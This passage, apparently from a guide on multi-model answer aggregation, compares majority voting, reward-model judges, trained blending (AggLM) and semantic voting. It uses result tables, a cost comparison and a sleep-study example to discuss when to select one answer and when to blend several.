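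Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model called AggLM to blend solutions. AggLM reads eight solutions to a maths problem, along with a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct, and writes its own. It was rewarded during training only if its final answer was right. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems. The three columns differ in how the eight solutions were produced, and "reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

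| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Reward model picks the best | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Blending, untrained | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| Blending, trained | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
| At least one of eight correct | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

The separate judge did worse than a simple count in the first two columns, although it was a 72-billion-parameter model trained on maths. It helped only where most solutions were wrong. The trained aggregator came first in all three columns, and it improved on the larger model's solutions despite being much smaller. Its lead over the majority vote was largest when few solutions gave the most common answer.

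However, the quality of the solutions mattered more than the method of combining them. A single solution from the small model with reasoning turned on scored 33.0%, while the best method for combining eight solutions written without reasoning scored 19.9%.

The choice of training problems mattered too. Zhao and colleagues kept every set of solutions in which the majority was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. Training on this mix raised the average by five points over the untrained version. Training only on the sets with a wrong majority gave almost no improvement. Training on every available set also gave almost none, perhaps because an aggregator that sees mostly correct majorities learns to follow them.

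All this depends on an answer key because the reward depends on one. To train an aggregator the same way to review sleep studies, someone would first have to decide which reviews are good.

The evidence for semantic voting on open text is less direct, because Jiang and colleagues used the scores to train models, not to choose answers for users. A model wrote 64 translations or summaries of each text, and they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one in the largest group. After training, translations from four languages into English were closer to human reference translations in all 24 combinations of model and language. When the models scored their own translations instead, the translations got worse in 15 of the 24. Scoring by similarity also took at most a few percent of the time that self-scoring took.

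This method suits translation because good translations of a sentence resemble each other, but good criticisms of a study may not. A rare criticism, such as the study's short duration, would score badly because it is rare, which is also what makes it valuable.

### What each method costs

The table counts the model calls for five proposers and the answers the models have to read after the proposals are made. The last column assumes 400-word answers and leaves out the question, the instructions and any reasoning.

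| Method | Calls | Answers read | Words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic voting | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 6 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Blended answer | 6 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Separate judge, all answers at once | 6 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Separate judge, every pair in both orders | 25 | 40 | 16,000 |
| Propose-then-vote, three candidates | 11 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Propose-then-vote, no duplicates | 11 | 30 | 12,000 |

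Semantic voting also needs a small embedding program to process the five answers, which takes very little compute. Propose-then-vote needs five model calls to propose answers, one to merge them and five to vote. If $n$ models produce a catalogue of $|K|$ candidates, the editor reads $n$ answers and the voters read $n|K|$ between them. For ten models with ten different answers, the total is 110 answers, or 44,000 words at 400 words each. If the details don't affect the choice, shortening each candidate to a sentence or two before the vote removes most of this reading.

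A fair comparison gives every method the same number of model calls. Eleven calls could also be used for ten proposals and one selector. If each proposal had an independent 30% chance of being good, going from five proposals to ten would raise coverage from 83% to 97%. The selector would then have to find a good answer among ten instead of five, and the results above suggest that finding a good answer is harder than generating one.

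### When to select and when to blend

Selection suits answers whose parts depend on each other, such as a program, a proof or a complete research plan. For example, of the changes proposed earlier for the sleep study, Q has ten of the twenty volunteers go without the app, and R recruits ten more people who go without it. A careless blend would leave ten people using the app and twenty not using it, which neither proposer intended. In Li and colleagues' tests, blending also added at most one point over a single answer on programming tasks.

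Blending suits answers that add to each other, such as lists of risks, summaries or reviews of a study. It can also produce a plan that is better than any of the proposals, which a vote can't do because it only chooses among them. For example, combining P's forty volunteers with Q's idea of splitting the group gives twenty people with the app and twenty without, which deals with both X and Y.

The maths results only partly fit this division, since a proof is a single whole and blending still helped. The model could check each step as it wrote, and borrow a correct step from a solution that went wrong later. Blending is probably safer when the model can check its work this way.

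The main risk with a blend is that it silently drops points, as Krishnan found with ideas that only one model had. The researcher can guard against this by using both methods. The committee first votes on separate points, each with its own approval share, and one model then writes up every point that passed the threshold. Anyone can check the finished text against the list of approved points for omissions.
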